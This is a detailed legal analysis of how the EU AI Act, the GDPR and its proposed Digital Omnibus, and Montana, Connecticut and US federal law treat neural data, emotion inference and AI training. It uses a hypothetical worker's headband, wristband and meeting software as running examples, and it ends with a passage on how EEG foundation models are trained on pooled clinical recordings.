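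Anyone who breaks one of the four bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. People can complain to the authorities about breaches. It is unclear whether any authority has yet penalised one. The recitals to the 2026 amendments, which describe problems in applying the Act so far, mention delays in setting up national authorities but no penalties for breaching the bans.

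### Dana's three products under the Act

If Dana works in the EU, the ban on inferring emotions protects her from her meeting software more than any of the laws in Chile, Colorado or California would. Her employer may not use it to infer her mood from her face or voice, whether or not a manager reviews the result, and the supplier may not sell it for that purpose. The software is still allowed to summarise what people said, and probably also to analyse the mood of her written messages. If her employer uses that analysis to judge her performance, the system will count as high-risk under a separate employment heading, but the duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

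The employer could still use the software to read a client's irritation during a sales call. This use is high-risk but lawful if the employer tells the client. The same camera might also capture employees such as Dana. The European Commission accepts that this sometimes happens with systems aimed at other people, as long as the organisation has safeguards and the employees face no adverse consequences.

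The headband is lawful because Dana bought it for herself. The Commission's exception for personal training seems to allow her to wear it at her desk to train her concentration, so long as her employer never sees the scores. If her employer handed out the headbands and collected the scores, it would probably break the ban, unless a lapse of attention in her job could put someone in danger, which is rarely the case for an accountant.

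The wristband's muscle signals are probably biometric data, since the European Commission's list includes gait, gestures and keystrokes, though not muscle signals themselves. Using them to work out which key Dana means to press is unlikely to count as emotion recognition, which would make this keyboard substitute a high-risk system. The definition of emotion recognition does cover "intentions", and the decoder literally infers one, but Recital 18 excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements, and Dana is issuing a command that she wants the device to recognise. Meta would be operating an emotion recognition system if it used the same signals to detect stress, but not if it used them to detect fatigue.

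The Act gives Dana very little control over training. The emotion ban stops her employer from using a mood classifier on its staff, but it does not stop a developer from training one to use on shoppers. The Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Its quality standards for high-risk systems cover matters such as bias and errors in the training data, but not whether the people in the data agreed to its use. The 2026 amendments let companies use special categories of personal data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias in many more kinds of AI system than before. Companies may do this only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards.

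The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful under other legislation. The Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) almost entirely intact, so the GDPR determines whether a company needs Dana's consent to train a model on her recordings.

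## 2024 to 2026: European data protection law on inferences and training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. It does not mention neural data, but its definition of personal data is broad enough to cover most brain recordings, as well as a person's voice, face and messages. A company needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses such data, and a much stronger one if the data belong to the special categories in Article 9. How strong a ground the company needs therefore depends on whether a recording, or a conclusion that software draws from it, belongs to one of those categories.

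### When a brain recording falls under Article 9

Article 9 covers data concerning health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and data that reveal race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership. It also covers biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. It prohibits processing these data, with ten exceptions.

In a 2024 paper, the EDPS and the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) wrote that neural data often falls within the special categories of personal data. They gave biometric and health data as examples but did not set out exactly when either category applies.

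The biometric category covers only data used to identify a person. Researchers have built login systems that use brain waves, and data from a headset that unlocked a computer this way would clearly qualify. Dana's headband does not identify her, so her recordings fall outside this category, and they may fall outside Colorado's too.

The health category is wider, because it covers any personal data related to physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. It would include an EEG that a company uses to detect epilepsy, and the ADHD diagnosis that some headband users enter in their profiles. A focus score is harder to classify. The EDPS and the AEPD warned that neural data from schools or games could allow conclusions about mental health, and said it would be alarming if anyone except a health care provider used the data to draw them. Bellamy and Bertoni (2024),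 in *Neurodata*, raise the possibility of treating all neural data as sensitive by default, whatever the purpose, which the GDPR does not do.

### Two rulings on indirect disclosure

The Court of Justice of the EU has read Article 9 of the GDPR broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name is not sensitive in itself, but a partner's name can reveal an official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data.

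In July 2023, the Court applied the same approach to profiling by a company in Case C-252/21. Meta linked Facebook accounts to records of users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which concerned dating, politics or health. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the processing allows sensitive information to be revealed, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

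Under this reasoning, a company that makes decoders cannot escape Article 9 by arguing that its depression flag is often wrong or that the company never set out to diagnose anyone. In October 2024, in a case about online pharmacies, the Court added that an order for medicines counts as health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer. This is relevant to decoders because their output is also a probability.

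### Does a mood or a focus score qualify?

The rulings widened how data can reveal a trait listed in Article 9, but they did not add traits to the list, which does not include boredom, irritation or concentration. Dana's meeting software could report that she was annoyed on Tuesday without revealing a listed trait. A report that she had sounded flat and withdrawn for three months would be different, because it points towards depression. If her headband company recorded her reactions to campaign videos, the results could reveal her political opinions.

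Raw EEG is more contentious. Neurologists use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, so on a literal reading of C-252/21, a company that stores raw EEG holds data that could reveal a health condition, even if it only computes a focus score. The difficulty with this reading is that almost any data could reveal something sensitive to a determined analyst. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a more moderate view in its guidelines on video cameras, which predate both rulings. Under those guidelines, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but it becomes sensitive if someone uses it to draw conclusions about health.

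The literal reading is more persuasive for a multi-channel research headset than for a consumer band with a few electrodes. Article 9 probably covers a year of recordings stored under a customer's name, but not a single focus score. The Court has not yet settled the question for neural data.

### What protects ordinary inferences

A mood report that falls outside Article 9 is still personal data. Dana can ask to see it and contest its accuracy, and her employer needs a legal ground for producing it. An employee's consent is rarely valid, because the employee may not feel free to refuse.

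The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. This makes it harder for an employer to avoid the rule by having a manager approve whatever the software suggests. California's equivalent rules do not apply to the employer if a manager genuinely reviews the suggestion.

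The GDPR protects people fairly well against persuasion. A person can object at any time to direct marketing and the profiling behind it, and the company must stop. In C-252/21 the Court found that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect it to personalise advertising with their data without consent, so Meta could not rely on its own commercial interest. Dana could make the same objection to a headband company that times offers to a fall in her focus score, and she would not have to show significant harm, as she would under the AI Act.

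### Opinion 28/2024 on training

Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large US technology companies, asked the EDPB in 2024 how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB responded that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which addresses when a model is anonymous, when a company may rely on its legitimate interest to train one, and how unlawful training affects later use.

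A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, it counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data was used to train it, directly or indirectly, or extract their data by querying it. Regulators decide this case by case. A model built to reproduce a particular person's voice from her recordings would clearly not qualify.

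A decoder calibrated to Dana would probably fail too, for the same reasons that it may fall under California's AB 1008. The general focus decoder has a better chance, but whether it passes depends on how much of those recordings an attacker could recover, which has to be tested for each model.

Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without consent if it passes a test with three steps:

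1. The company identifies a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, so a less intrusive method would not do.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not override it.

The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users, or using AI to improve cybersecurity, can satisfy the first step of the legitimate interest test. In the third step, the balancing test, regulators look closely at what people could reasonably expect when the company collected their data. Baker Botts' *EDPB releases opinion on the use of personal data with artificial intelligence* explains that if the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards that reduce the impact, such as pseudonymisation, smaller datasets or clearer information. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, by the law firm CMS, stresses that legitimate interest cannot be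 the default ground for training.

The effect of unlawful training depends mainly on whether personal data remain in the model. If they do, and the same company uses the model, regulators assess case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company deploys the model, it should first carry out an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful.

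Under the last rule, a company that trains a decoder on its customers' recordings without permission may keep using it if the company can prove that none of the recordings can be recovered. Regulators can still fine the company for the training, and the EDPB mentions orders to delete the dataset or even the model.

### Why legitimate interest is not enough for sensitive data

Opinion 28/2024 largely does not address Article 9. The Court has held that a company processing health data needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Legitimate interest is a ground under Article 6 but is not one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, so a company processing health data could pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test and still break the law.

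Few of the Article 9 exceptions suit commercial training. One covers data that a person has manifestly made public, which does not describe EEG recorded by a headband. Another covers scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law and with safeguards. That leaves explicit consent. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson writes that no Article 9 condition fits model development neatly, because developers who collect data widely are likely to pick up sensitive data.

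The EDPB has offered developers of generative AI some relief in draft guidelines on web scraping. Incidental sensitive data may fall outside the strict prohibition if four conditions are met:

- the processing resembles that of a search engine;
- the developer did not intend to collect the data;
- it was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether they would turn up;
- the developer takes measures to prevent their spread.

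A headband company meets almost none of these conditions. Its product exists to record brain activity, so the collection is not incidental. A developer that scrapes the web cannot ask millions of strangers for consent. This practical problem behind the guidelines hardly affects a headband company, which can ask every customer through its phone app.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. One half of the package led to the AI Act amendments of July 2026. The other half, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation and matters for neural data in three ways.

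| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Whether data are personal depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Definition unchanged, but a new Article 25a treats pseudonymised data as not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person |
| AI development and operation | New Article 88c confirms legitimate interest as a ground | Similar Article 88bis, with safeguards and a right to object whatever the legal ground |
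| Sensitive data in AI development | New exception in Article 9(2)(k) | Exception for incidental, leftover data, which the company must delete when it finds them |

ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the Commission's two AI provisions, and Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the Council's version. The Council would require a company that finds sensitive data it cannot technically delete to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A leaked early draft of the Commission's proposal would also have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. This limit would have undone the ruling in C-184/20, but the Commission dropped it.

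The member states, which negotiate in the Council, changed their position on AI during 2026. Their first draft removed several of the Commission's most far-reaching changes, including the new definition of personal data. EDRi welcomed the removals on behalf of European digital rights groups in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the member states also opposed Article 88c, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that includes Article 88bis.

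According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Germany had proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was hardly a defence of strict privacy law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Until those negotiations finish, the present GDPR and Opinion 28/2024 apply.

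### The case for and against

Supporters mainly argue that the changes would make Europe more competitive. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that Aura Salla, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the package, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Supporters also argue that Article 88bis would give legal certainty to the many developers who already train on the ground of legitimate interest without knowing whether courts will accept it. Truth on the Market, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), supported both of the Commission's AI provisions. It regretted that the member states had rejected a plan to give a body other than the EDPB a say in when data stop being personal, because it thought the regulators resist any real limit to the concept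 of personal data.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, objected that the Commission's definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Latvia told the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Marina Kaljurand, who shares the Parliament file with Salla, doubts that weakening fundamental rights would make Europe more competitive. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), an appeal by a coalition that includes unions, consumer groups and academics, predicts that the changes will add complexity and legal uncertainty instead of removing them.

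The sharpest criticism comes from the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation noyb, whose *AI* (2026) describes the Council's text as a "digital expropriation" that would make any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That seems overstated. Cornelißen points out that the new article refers to legitimate interest as the GDPR already defines it, which includes weighing people's interests. noyb is largely right, though, that the added safeguards repeat existing duties. The text would probably make it harder for a regulator to rule that training on customers' data fails the balance, because legislators would have named it as an acceptable purpose.

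Schrems also argues that the change favours the mostly American companies that already hold vast amounts of data. This argument is somewhat persuasive for neural data, because Meta, with its wristband, is better placed to gather recordings on a large scale than a small European headband maker.

### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its main data protection treaty, Convention 108, was the first binding international treaty on the subject and is also open to countries outside Europe. An updated version, known as Convention 108+, protects data for what they reveal about matters such as health or political opinions. Like Article 9, it does not name neural data, so it has much the same gap.

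The committee that oversees the convention has been drafting non-binding guidelines on neural data, which could give national regulators a shared interpretation of the treaty. In a 2025 discussion covered in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2*, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Ana Brian-Nougrères, called for classifying neural data as a special category with the highest protection and named Convention 108+ as a basis for international cooperation.

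The EDPS and the AEPD quoted a proposal to protect neurorights under another Council of Europe treaty, the Oviedo Convention on biology and medicine, perhaps through additional protocols. The convention's medical focus suits implants better than headbands sold as wellness products. Kiesow Cortez noted in 2025 that both the Council of Europe and the EU had issued expert reports on neurotechnology but no dedicated law.

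### The headband maker's new decoder

Suppose Dana's headband company still has the recordings it collected from 50,000 European customers to produce focus scores, and now wants to use them to train a decoder that detects anxiety.

The recordings are personal data because the company holds them under customers' accounts. They are probably also sensitive data, because anxiety can be a symptom of illness. The company also needs labels to train the decoder, and these might come from mental health questionnaires. Linking those answers to EEG would make the combined dataset health data under almost any interpretation. The company therefore needs explicit consent to use the data for training. A line in its terms of use about improving services would not be enough.

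A modest upgrade to the focus decoder is a closer case. If the company can show that the recordings are not health data, it may try to rely on legitimate interest. Its interest in a better product is real, but the Court doubted in C-252/21 that product improvement could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, given the scale of the tracking. Necessity is the weakest part of the company's argument. Meta trained its wristband decoders on recordings from volunteers who came in for the purpose, so a headband company would have to explain why it could not do the same. A customer who buys a focus trainer might expect some tuning of its software. The company's case would be stronger if it offered an opt-out before training started, stored the recordings only briefly and removed names.

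If Dana agrees and later withdraws her consent, the company must stop using her recordings and, unless it has another legal ground, delete them. Training it finished before she withdrew remains lawful. If the company never had a valid legal ground, a regulator could order it to delete the dataset and possibly the decoder.

The Council's version of the Omnibus would help the company with the focus upgrade but not with the anxiety decoder, since its exception for sensitive data covers only data that a developer collects by accident. Article 25a could matter more, because the company might remove customers' names and sell the recordings to a specialist in decoders. If the specialist could not identify anyone, the recordings would not be personal data for the specialist, which could train on them without having to comply with the GDPR. The seller would still need a legal ground for the sale.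 Because brain signals differ between people, a buyer that also sold its own headsets could perhaps match the recordings to named customers, and the GDPR would then apply to that buyer in full.

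## 2025: Montana, Connecticut and the gap in US federal law

In 2025 Montana and Connecticut followed Colorado and California in adding nervous system data to an existing privacy statute. Montana added a broad definition to a law about genetic testing, while Connecticut added a narrower one to a general privacy law that now applies to most businesses that hold such data, however small. Congress has passed no law on neural data, so Americans' rights over their brain recordings still depend mainly on where they live.

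### Montana's definition and consents

Montana's Senate Bill 163 took effect on 1 October 2025. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) protects "neurotechnology data", which is information that fits any of three descriptions:

- a neurotechnology device captured it;
- it is "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems";
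- it is associated with the activity of neurons or of glial cells, which support neurons.

The definition excludes "nonneural information", meaning information about "the downstream physical effects of neural activity". The act's examples are pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate. California's statute uses the term "nonneural information" without defining it. Morrison Foerster's *Neural Data Added to Montana’s Genetic Information Privacy Act* gives the example of a person who wears an EEG headset during a memory test. The electrical signals are neurotechnology data, but a physical reaction such as sweating is not.

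A company under the act must first get express consent that describes how it will use the data, who inside the company can see the results and how it may share them. It then needs further consent for each of the following:

- transferring the data to a third party, which it must name;
- using the data beyond the product's primary purpose and "inherent contextual uses";
- passing the data to others for research, or doing research of its own for publication;
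- marketing to the customer on the basis of her data;
- selling the data.

Customers can see and delete their data and revoke consent. The company may not give the data to an employer, or to a health, life or long-term care insurer, without express consent.

These rules would restrict training more than Colorado's or California's do. Dana's headband company could probably tune its focus score as an inherent use, but it would need separate consent to build an anxiety decoder from the same recordings. The marketing rule does not cover customised offers in a company's own app, where an offer timed to a low focus score would most likely appear.

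### Who has to comply in Montana

The consent duties apply to an "entity", a term SB 163 did not redefine. An entity either sells genetic tests directly to consumers or "collects, uses, or analyzes genetic data", so on a literal reading, a company that sells only brain-sensing headbands has no duties under the act. Victory suggests that legislators may have kept the old definition by accident.

Other parts of the text support the literal reading. "Express consent" still means a response to a notice about genetic data. The initial consent must describe the neurotechnology data that a company collects through its "genetic testing product or service", a phrase that does not describe a neurotechnology headband.

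The act's purpose supports a broader reading. Legislators found that consumer neurotechnologies "operate without regulation or data protection standards", but genetic testing companies do not normally record brain signals, so under the literal reading the new consent rules would apply to almost no one. The statute also applies its definitions "unless the context clearly indicates otherwise", which gives a court some room to depart from that reading. Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, tells companies that Montana's law covers anyone who handles residents' neural data, though she does not discuss the definition of "entity". Collins (2026), in testimony to Vermont legislators titled *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, likewise describes the act as extending a wide array of genetic privacy protections to neurotechnology data.

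The literal reading seems stronger, because a court that rejected it would have to disregard several clauses. Until the legislature corrects the definition, a headband company has a reasonable argument for ignoring the act. The limits on government do not have this problem. Police need a warrant or an investigative subpoena, based on probable cause, to search a consumer neurotechnology database, unless the person has waived her privacy.

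### Connecticut's definition

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025), known as SB 1295, adds neural data to the categories of sensitive data in the state's privacy act. It defines neural data as any information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system". The privacy amendments took effect on 1 July 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026).

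Legislators seem to have left out the peripheral nervous system deliberately. In April 2025, an analysis of a sister bill, SB 1356, described neural data as coming from the "central or peripheral nervous system" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). A later amendment to that bill, *An Act Concerning Data Privacy, Online Monitoring, Social Media, Data Brokers* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), dropped the peripheral system, and SB 1295 uses the same shorter wording. Mathews thinks legislators probably considered peripheral signals less sensitive.

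The shorter wording avoids treating every mouse movement as brain data, but it classifies signals by where in the body they originate, which is a poor guide to how much they reveal. Victory also doubts that anyone can fully separate data from the two systems, since the systems work together.

The definition covers the data from Dana's headband and almost certainly her focus score, which the company produces by measuring her brain. Since July 2026 the act has covered any business that processes Connecticut consumers' sensitive data, whatever its size, so a company like Neurable could no longer be exempt for being too small. The act exempts nonprofits, health providers covered by HIPAA, and insurers. It also excludes people acting as employees, so it gives Dana no rights over her meeting software.

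### Are the wristband's signals neural data?

The wristband records the voltage of muscles, which receive signals from the central nervous system through peripheral nerves. A lawyer can therefore describe the same recording as central nervous system data, peripheral nervous system data or not neural data at all.

In Montana, Dana's lawyer would argue that the band captures the commands of her peripheral nerves. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste class EMG as neural data on this basis, and Mathews also lists it among the signals companies should inventory. Meta could answer that a muscle's voltage is a downstream effect of the nerve's activity, and that the act expressly excludes motor activity. Meta's argument is slightly better. Even if Dana won on this point, the consent rules would apply to Meta only if it also counted as an "entity".

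In Connecticut, Dana would have to argue that the band indirectly measures her spinal cord. The argument is physiologically defensible, but a court would probably reject it because it would extend the law to most of the peripheral signals that legislators removed from the sister bill.

| What the device records | Within Montana's definition? | Within Connecticut's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalp voltage (headband) | Yes | Yes |
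| Voltage from an electrode on a nerve in the arm | Yes | No |
| Muscle voltage (wristband) | Disputed | Almost certainly not |
| Wrist motion (wristband) | No | No |
| Voice, face and typed text (meeting software) | No | No |

Two other categories in Connecticut's law could cover the wristband's signals, depending on how Meta uses them. If Meta used them to detect a tremor, they would become "consumer health data", which includes any personal data a company uses to identify a physical or mental health condition. If it used the wearer's muscle pattern to unlock the glasses, the pattern would probably be biometric data. IAPP's *Double toil and trouble in Connecticut's privacy amendment* says SB 1295 protects biometric data regardless of purpose, but the act's definition refers to patterns "used to identify a specific individual".

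Like Colorado's rules on inferences, the health category also applies to non-neural data, such as typing that an app uses to detect depression.

### Necessity, sale and training in Connecticut

Connecticut requires the same kind of opt-in consent for neural data as Colorado does for sensitive data. SB 1295 also requires the processing to be "reasonably necessary in relation to the purposes for which such sensitive data are processed". Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, says the change may be "trivial at best and circular at worst", because the company chooses the purposes. If the headband company lists "developing new decoders" as a purpose, training is necessary for that purpose. Connecticut considered a stricter rule like Maryland's, which limits the use of data to what a company needs to provide the product the customer asked for.

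The rule on new purposes is stronger. A company must get consent for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to nor compatible with the ones it disclosed. The act lists factors for deciding this, including what the customer could reasonably expect and how the new use might affect them. The 2025 text applied only to a "material" new purpose, but an amendment by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) deleted that word, effective 1 October 2026.

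Selling neural data requires consent as well. Kim thinks the aim is to stop companies from bundling permission to sell with the permissions a product needs to work. The definition of a sale excludes transfers to affiliates and transfers in a merger or bankruptcy. If the company that makes Dana's headband went bankrupt, her recordings could pass to a buyer without her separate consent to a sale.

The act's largest gap for AI training is its exemption for internal research. The act's obligations do not restrict a company from using data internally to "develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". A headband company that trains a new anxiety decoder in-house could rely on this even if a customer had never agreed to the training. A regulator might reply that the research stops being internal once the company sells the decoder, but the word "develop" makes that argument hard to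 sustain. The exemption would not cover giving the recordings to an outside AI developer.

### The statement about language models

SB 1295 also requires each company's privacy notice to state whether it "collects, uses or sells personal data for the purpose of training large language models". The company must link to the notice from its home page and its app's download page, so a buyer can check this before paying.

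The statement gives the attorney general something definite to enforce. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026), the office has carried out five sweeps of privacy notices. Its first settlement under the act was with TicketNetwork, a ticket seller. The company had 60 days to fix an unreadable privacy notice with broken request forms, but it took more than a year and paid $85,000 to settle.

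Under this duty, the company does not have to identify the model, list the kinds of data it used or tell Dana whether her own data were included. She also gains no right to refuse or to have her data removed from a trained model. The required statement covers only large language models, and most neurotechnology uses other kinds. The act does not define "large language model", but in ordinary usage a focus decoder is not one. The headband company could train decoders on every customer's EEG and truthfully state that it does not train large language models.

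A less noticed duty may help Dana more. If a company materially changes its practices in a way that affects data it already holds, it must notify the affected customers and give them a reasonable chance to withdraw consent. The duty applies to any kind of model, although a company could argue that the exemption for internal research overrides it.

### Profiling and prices

Under SB 1295, consumers can also see the inferences a company has drawn from their data, unless this would reveal a trade secret. Dana could ask her headband company for any estimate of her anxiety as well as her focus scores.

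Connecticut gives consumers further rights when profiling contributes to an automated decision about lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment or health care. They can opt out beforehand, even if a human is also involved in the decision. Afterwards they can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it, but only "if feasible". Kim contrasts this with Minnesota, whose law has no such condition and so pushes companies to build systems they can explain. Connecticut lets people correct the data and have the decision reconsidered only for housing decisions.

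The act exempts many of the organisations that make these decisions, including insurers, universities and most banks. It also exempts data that employers collect from people as applicants and staff. The profiling rights would help Dana more against a landlord or an online lender that bought her focus scores.

The consent rule covers advertising, even though advertising is not on the list of decisions. A headband company would need Dana's agreement before timing offers to her low focus scores, and it could not plausibly describe those offers as internal research.

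From February 2027, Connecticut will also bar retailers from setting customised prices using personal data they collect through sensors or similar technology, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026). The ban applies whether or not the data are neural. A headband company that raised its upgrade price when Dana was tired would break the ban, but a discount offered at the same moment could be lawful if the company prominently posted the terms.

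### What federal law offers

No federal statute deals specifically with neural data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). For companies not covered by HIPAA, the main federal constraint is the Federal Trade Commission's power under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

The commission can act against an unfair practice even if the company broke no promise. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. Secretly timing offers to reach thousands of headband users when they are tired might therefore count as substantial injury, whereas the EU's ban on manipulation probably requires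 significant harm to individuals.

This power applies to any kind of data, so it covers mood software as well as headsets. But the commission has to build each case from general principles, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It can impose other remedies through settlements, which have included requiring companies to delete models.

In 2025 three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, asked Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson to investigate developers of brain-computer interfaces. According to Fierce Biotech's *Senators call for probe into brain-computer interfaces*, they argued that neural data can reveal mental health conditions and emotional states "even when anonymized".

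In September the same senators introduced the U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act. It would give the commission a year to study neural data and report to Congress, and authorise $10 million for the work, but it would set no rules for companies.

The bill covers more than any of the four state laws. Besides signals from the central and peripheral nervous systems, it includes "other related data" that can reveal mental states, such as voice analysis, facial expressions, eye tracking and heart rate variability. That description fits Dana's meeting software. The commission's study would have to consider separate consent for using the data in computational models of the brain, limits on targeted advertising, and uses that the law should forbid even with consent.

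The bill would place a binding limit only on federal agencies. After the report, the White House would write guidance on agencies' use of neurotechnology, and agencies would have to follow it starting a year after it became binding. If every office took the full time allowed, agencies would have to comply about two years and eight months after the bill became law.

The commission can already study an industry and order companies to answer questions, so the bill would mainly require this work and provide for its funding. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill in committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

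The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, has begun studying mental privacy. A model act could replace four different definitions with one, but each legislature would have to adopt it. Some bills in Congress would also override state privacy laws.

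## 2025 and 2026: brain recordings become training data

Legislators in Montana and Connecticut mostly had in mind a company that records its own customers and then finds new uses for the recordings. But to build many of the strongest EEG models, researchers now train one general model on recordings pooled from hospital archives and hundreds of laboratory studies, then adapt it to a particular task. They call the general model a foundation model, the term also used for the models behind chatbots. The people whose recordings are pooled usually have no connection with the company that ends up using the model.

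### How an EEG foundation model learns

A typical example is the model in *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025). Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme later retrained it from scratch and described each step in *EEGDash Corpus* (2026).

Software converts every recording to 200 measurements a second, filters out very slow and very fast activity, and cuts the rest into ten-second samples. It then divides each electrode's signal in a sample into 11 slightly overlapping one-second patches. A clinical recording with 19 electrodes yields 209 patches per sample.

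Next the software hides 55 percent of the patches, in blocks that run across electrodes and time. The model receives the remaining 94 or so, along with the electrodes' positions on the head, and tries to fill in the other 115. Training corrects the model after each guess and runs through the whole pool 17 times. Meta's wristband team needed a label for every gesture, but this method needs no labels because the hidden signal is the correct answer. A hospital's old recordings are therefore useful even if nobody knows what the patients were doing or thinking.

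To adapt the model, developers keep its encoder, which turns a stretch of EEG into a list of numbers called an embedding. They train a small classifier on embeddings from a modest set of labelled recordings, and either leave the encoder fixed or adjust it as well. El Ouahidi and colleagues adapted REVE to tasks including the detection of seizures, sleep stages, mental workload and emotions. On one emotion dataset it scored 0.56 out of 1, against 0.41 for a small network trained only on that dataset. On recordings from a study of major depression it scored 0.96, against 0.92. These recordings come from research and clinical equipment, so the scores may not carry over to a headband with a few electrodes.

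Developers can complete the first, general stage of training before deciding whether the model will detect seizures or emotions. Purpose limitation is hard to apply to such a model because a developer cannot name purposes it has not yet chosen.

### Whose recordings are in the pool

REVE's pool holds 61,415 hours of EEG from 92 datasets and about 25,000 people. Shahi and colleagues report that four clinical archives supply more than 80 percent of the hours. Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia runs the best known of these archives. The field relies heavily on it, according to Portmann and Morishima's *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (2026).

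The largest collection in *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), by a team that includes Microsoft Research Asia, has 79,910 hours of brain recordings from 505 datasets. More than a third of those hours come from I-CARE, which recorded intensive care patients after cardiac arrest, and over a quarter come from Temple. Many of the I-CARE patients were unconscious, so they could not have agreed to AI training at the time. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does little to prevent this use because it stops applying once a hospital has removed identifying details as the rules prescribe.

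The largest archives require users to register and forbid them to redistribute the files. Shahi and colleagues therefore tested how well a model could perform without these archives. They assembled 77 datasets that anyone may redistribute, with 14,075 hours of recordings from 7,272 people, and trained the same model on those alone. With the encoder left fixed, their model scored 0.331 on seven test tasks, where 0 is chance level, and the original scored 0.333. When they adjusted the whole model to each task, their model scored 0.273 and the original 0.301. The open collection has less than a quarter of REVE's hours, but its recordings use many more electrodes, so it contains roughly 79 percent as many patches.

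Almost 99 percent of the hours in this open collection are under licences that permit commercial use, so a headband company could train on nearly all of it. But that permission comes from the laboratory that deposited the files, and a volunteer in a memory experiment may not have agreed to help build an emotion detector.

Variety in training data seems to matter more than volume. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEEG-Bench*, tested models on 58 datasets and found that models trained on more datasets tend to rank higher. In *LaBraM at Scale*, encoders trained on about 5,000 hours from 521 datasets beat encoders of the same size trained on 25,067 hours from nine. The smallest encoder did best with 16,000 to 25,000 hours and got worse with more.

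These results matter for any legal test of necessity, such as the GDPR's or Vermont's. A headband company could start by training on public recordings, so it would have to explain why it also needs its customers' recordings. It may have a good reason, because a few electrodes on the forehead pick up a different signal than a hospital cap does.

### What decoders can do now

In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas reconstructed continuous language from fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The output captured the general meaning and some of the exact wording, according to Szoszkiewicz and Yuste. Since then, the most striking results have come from implants.

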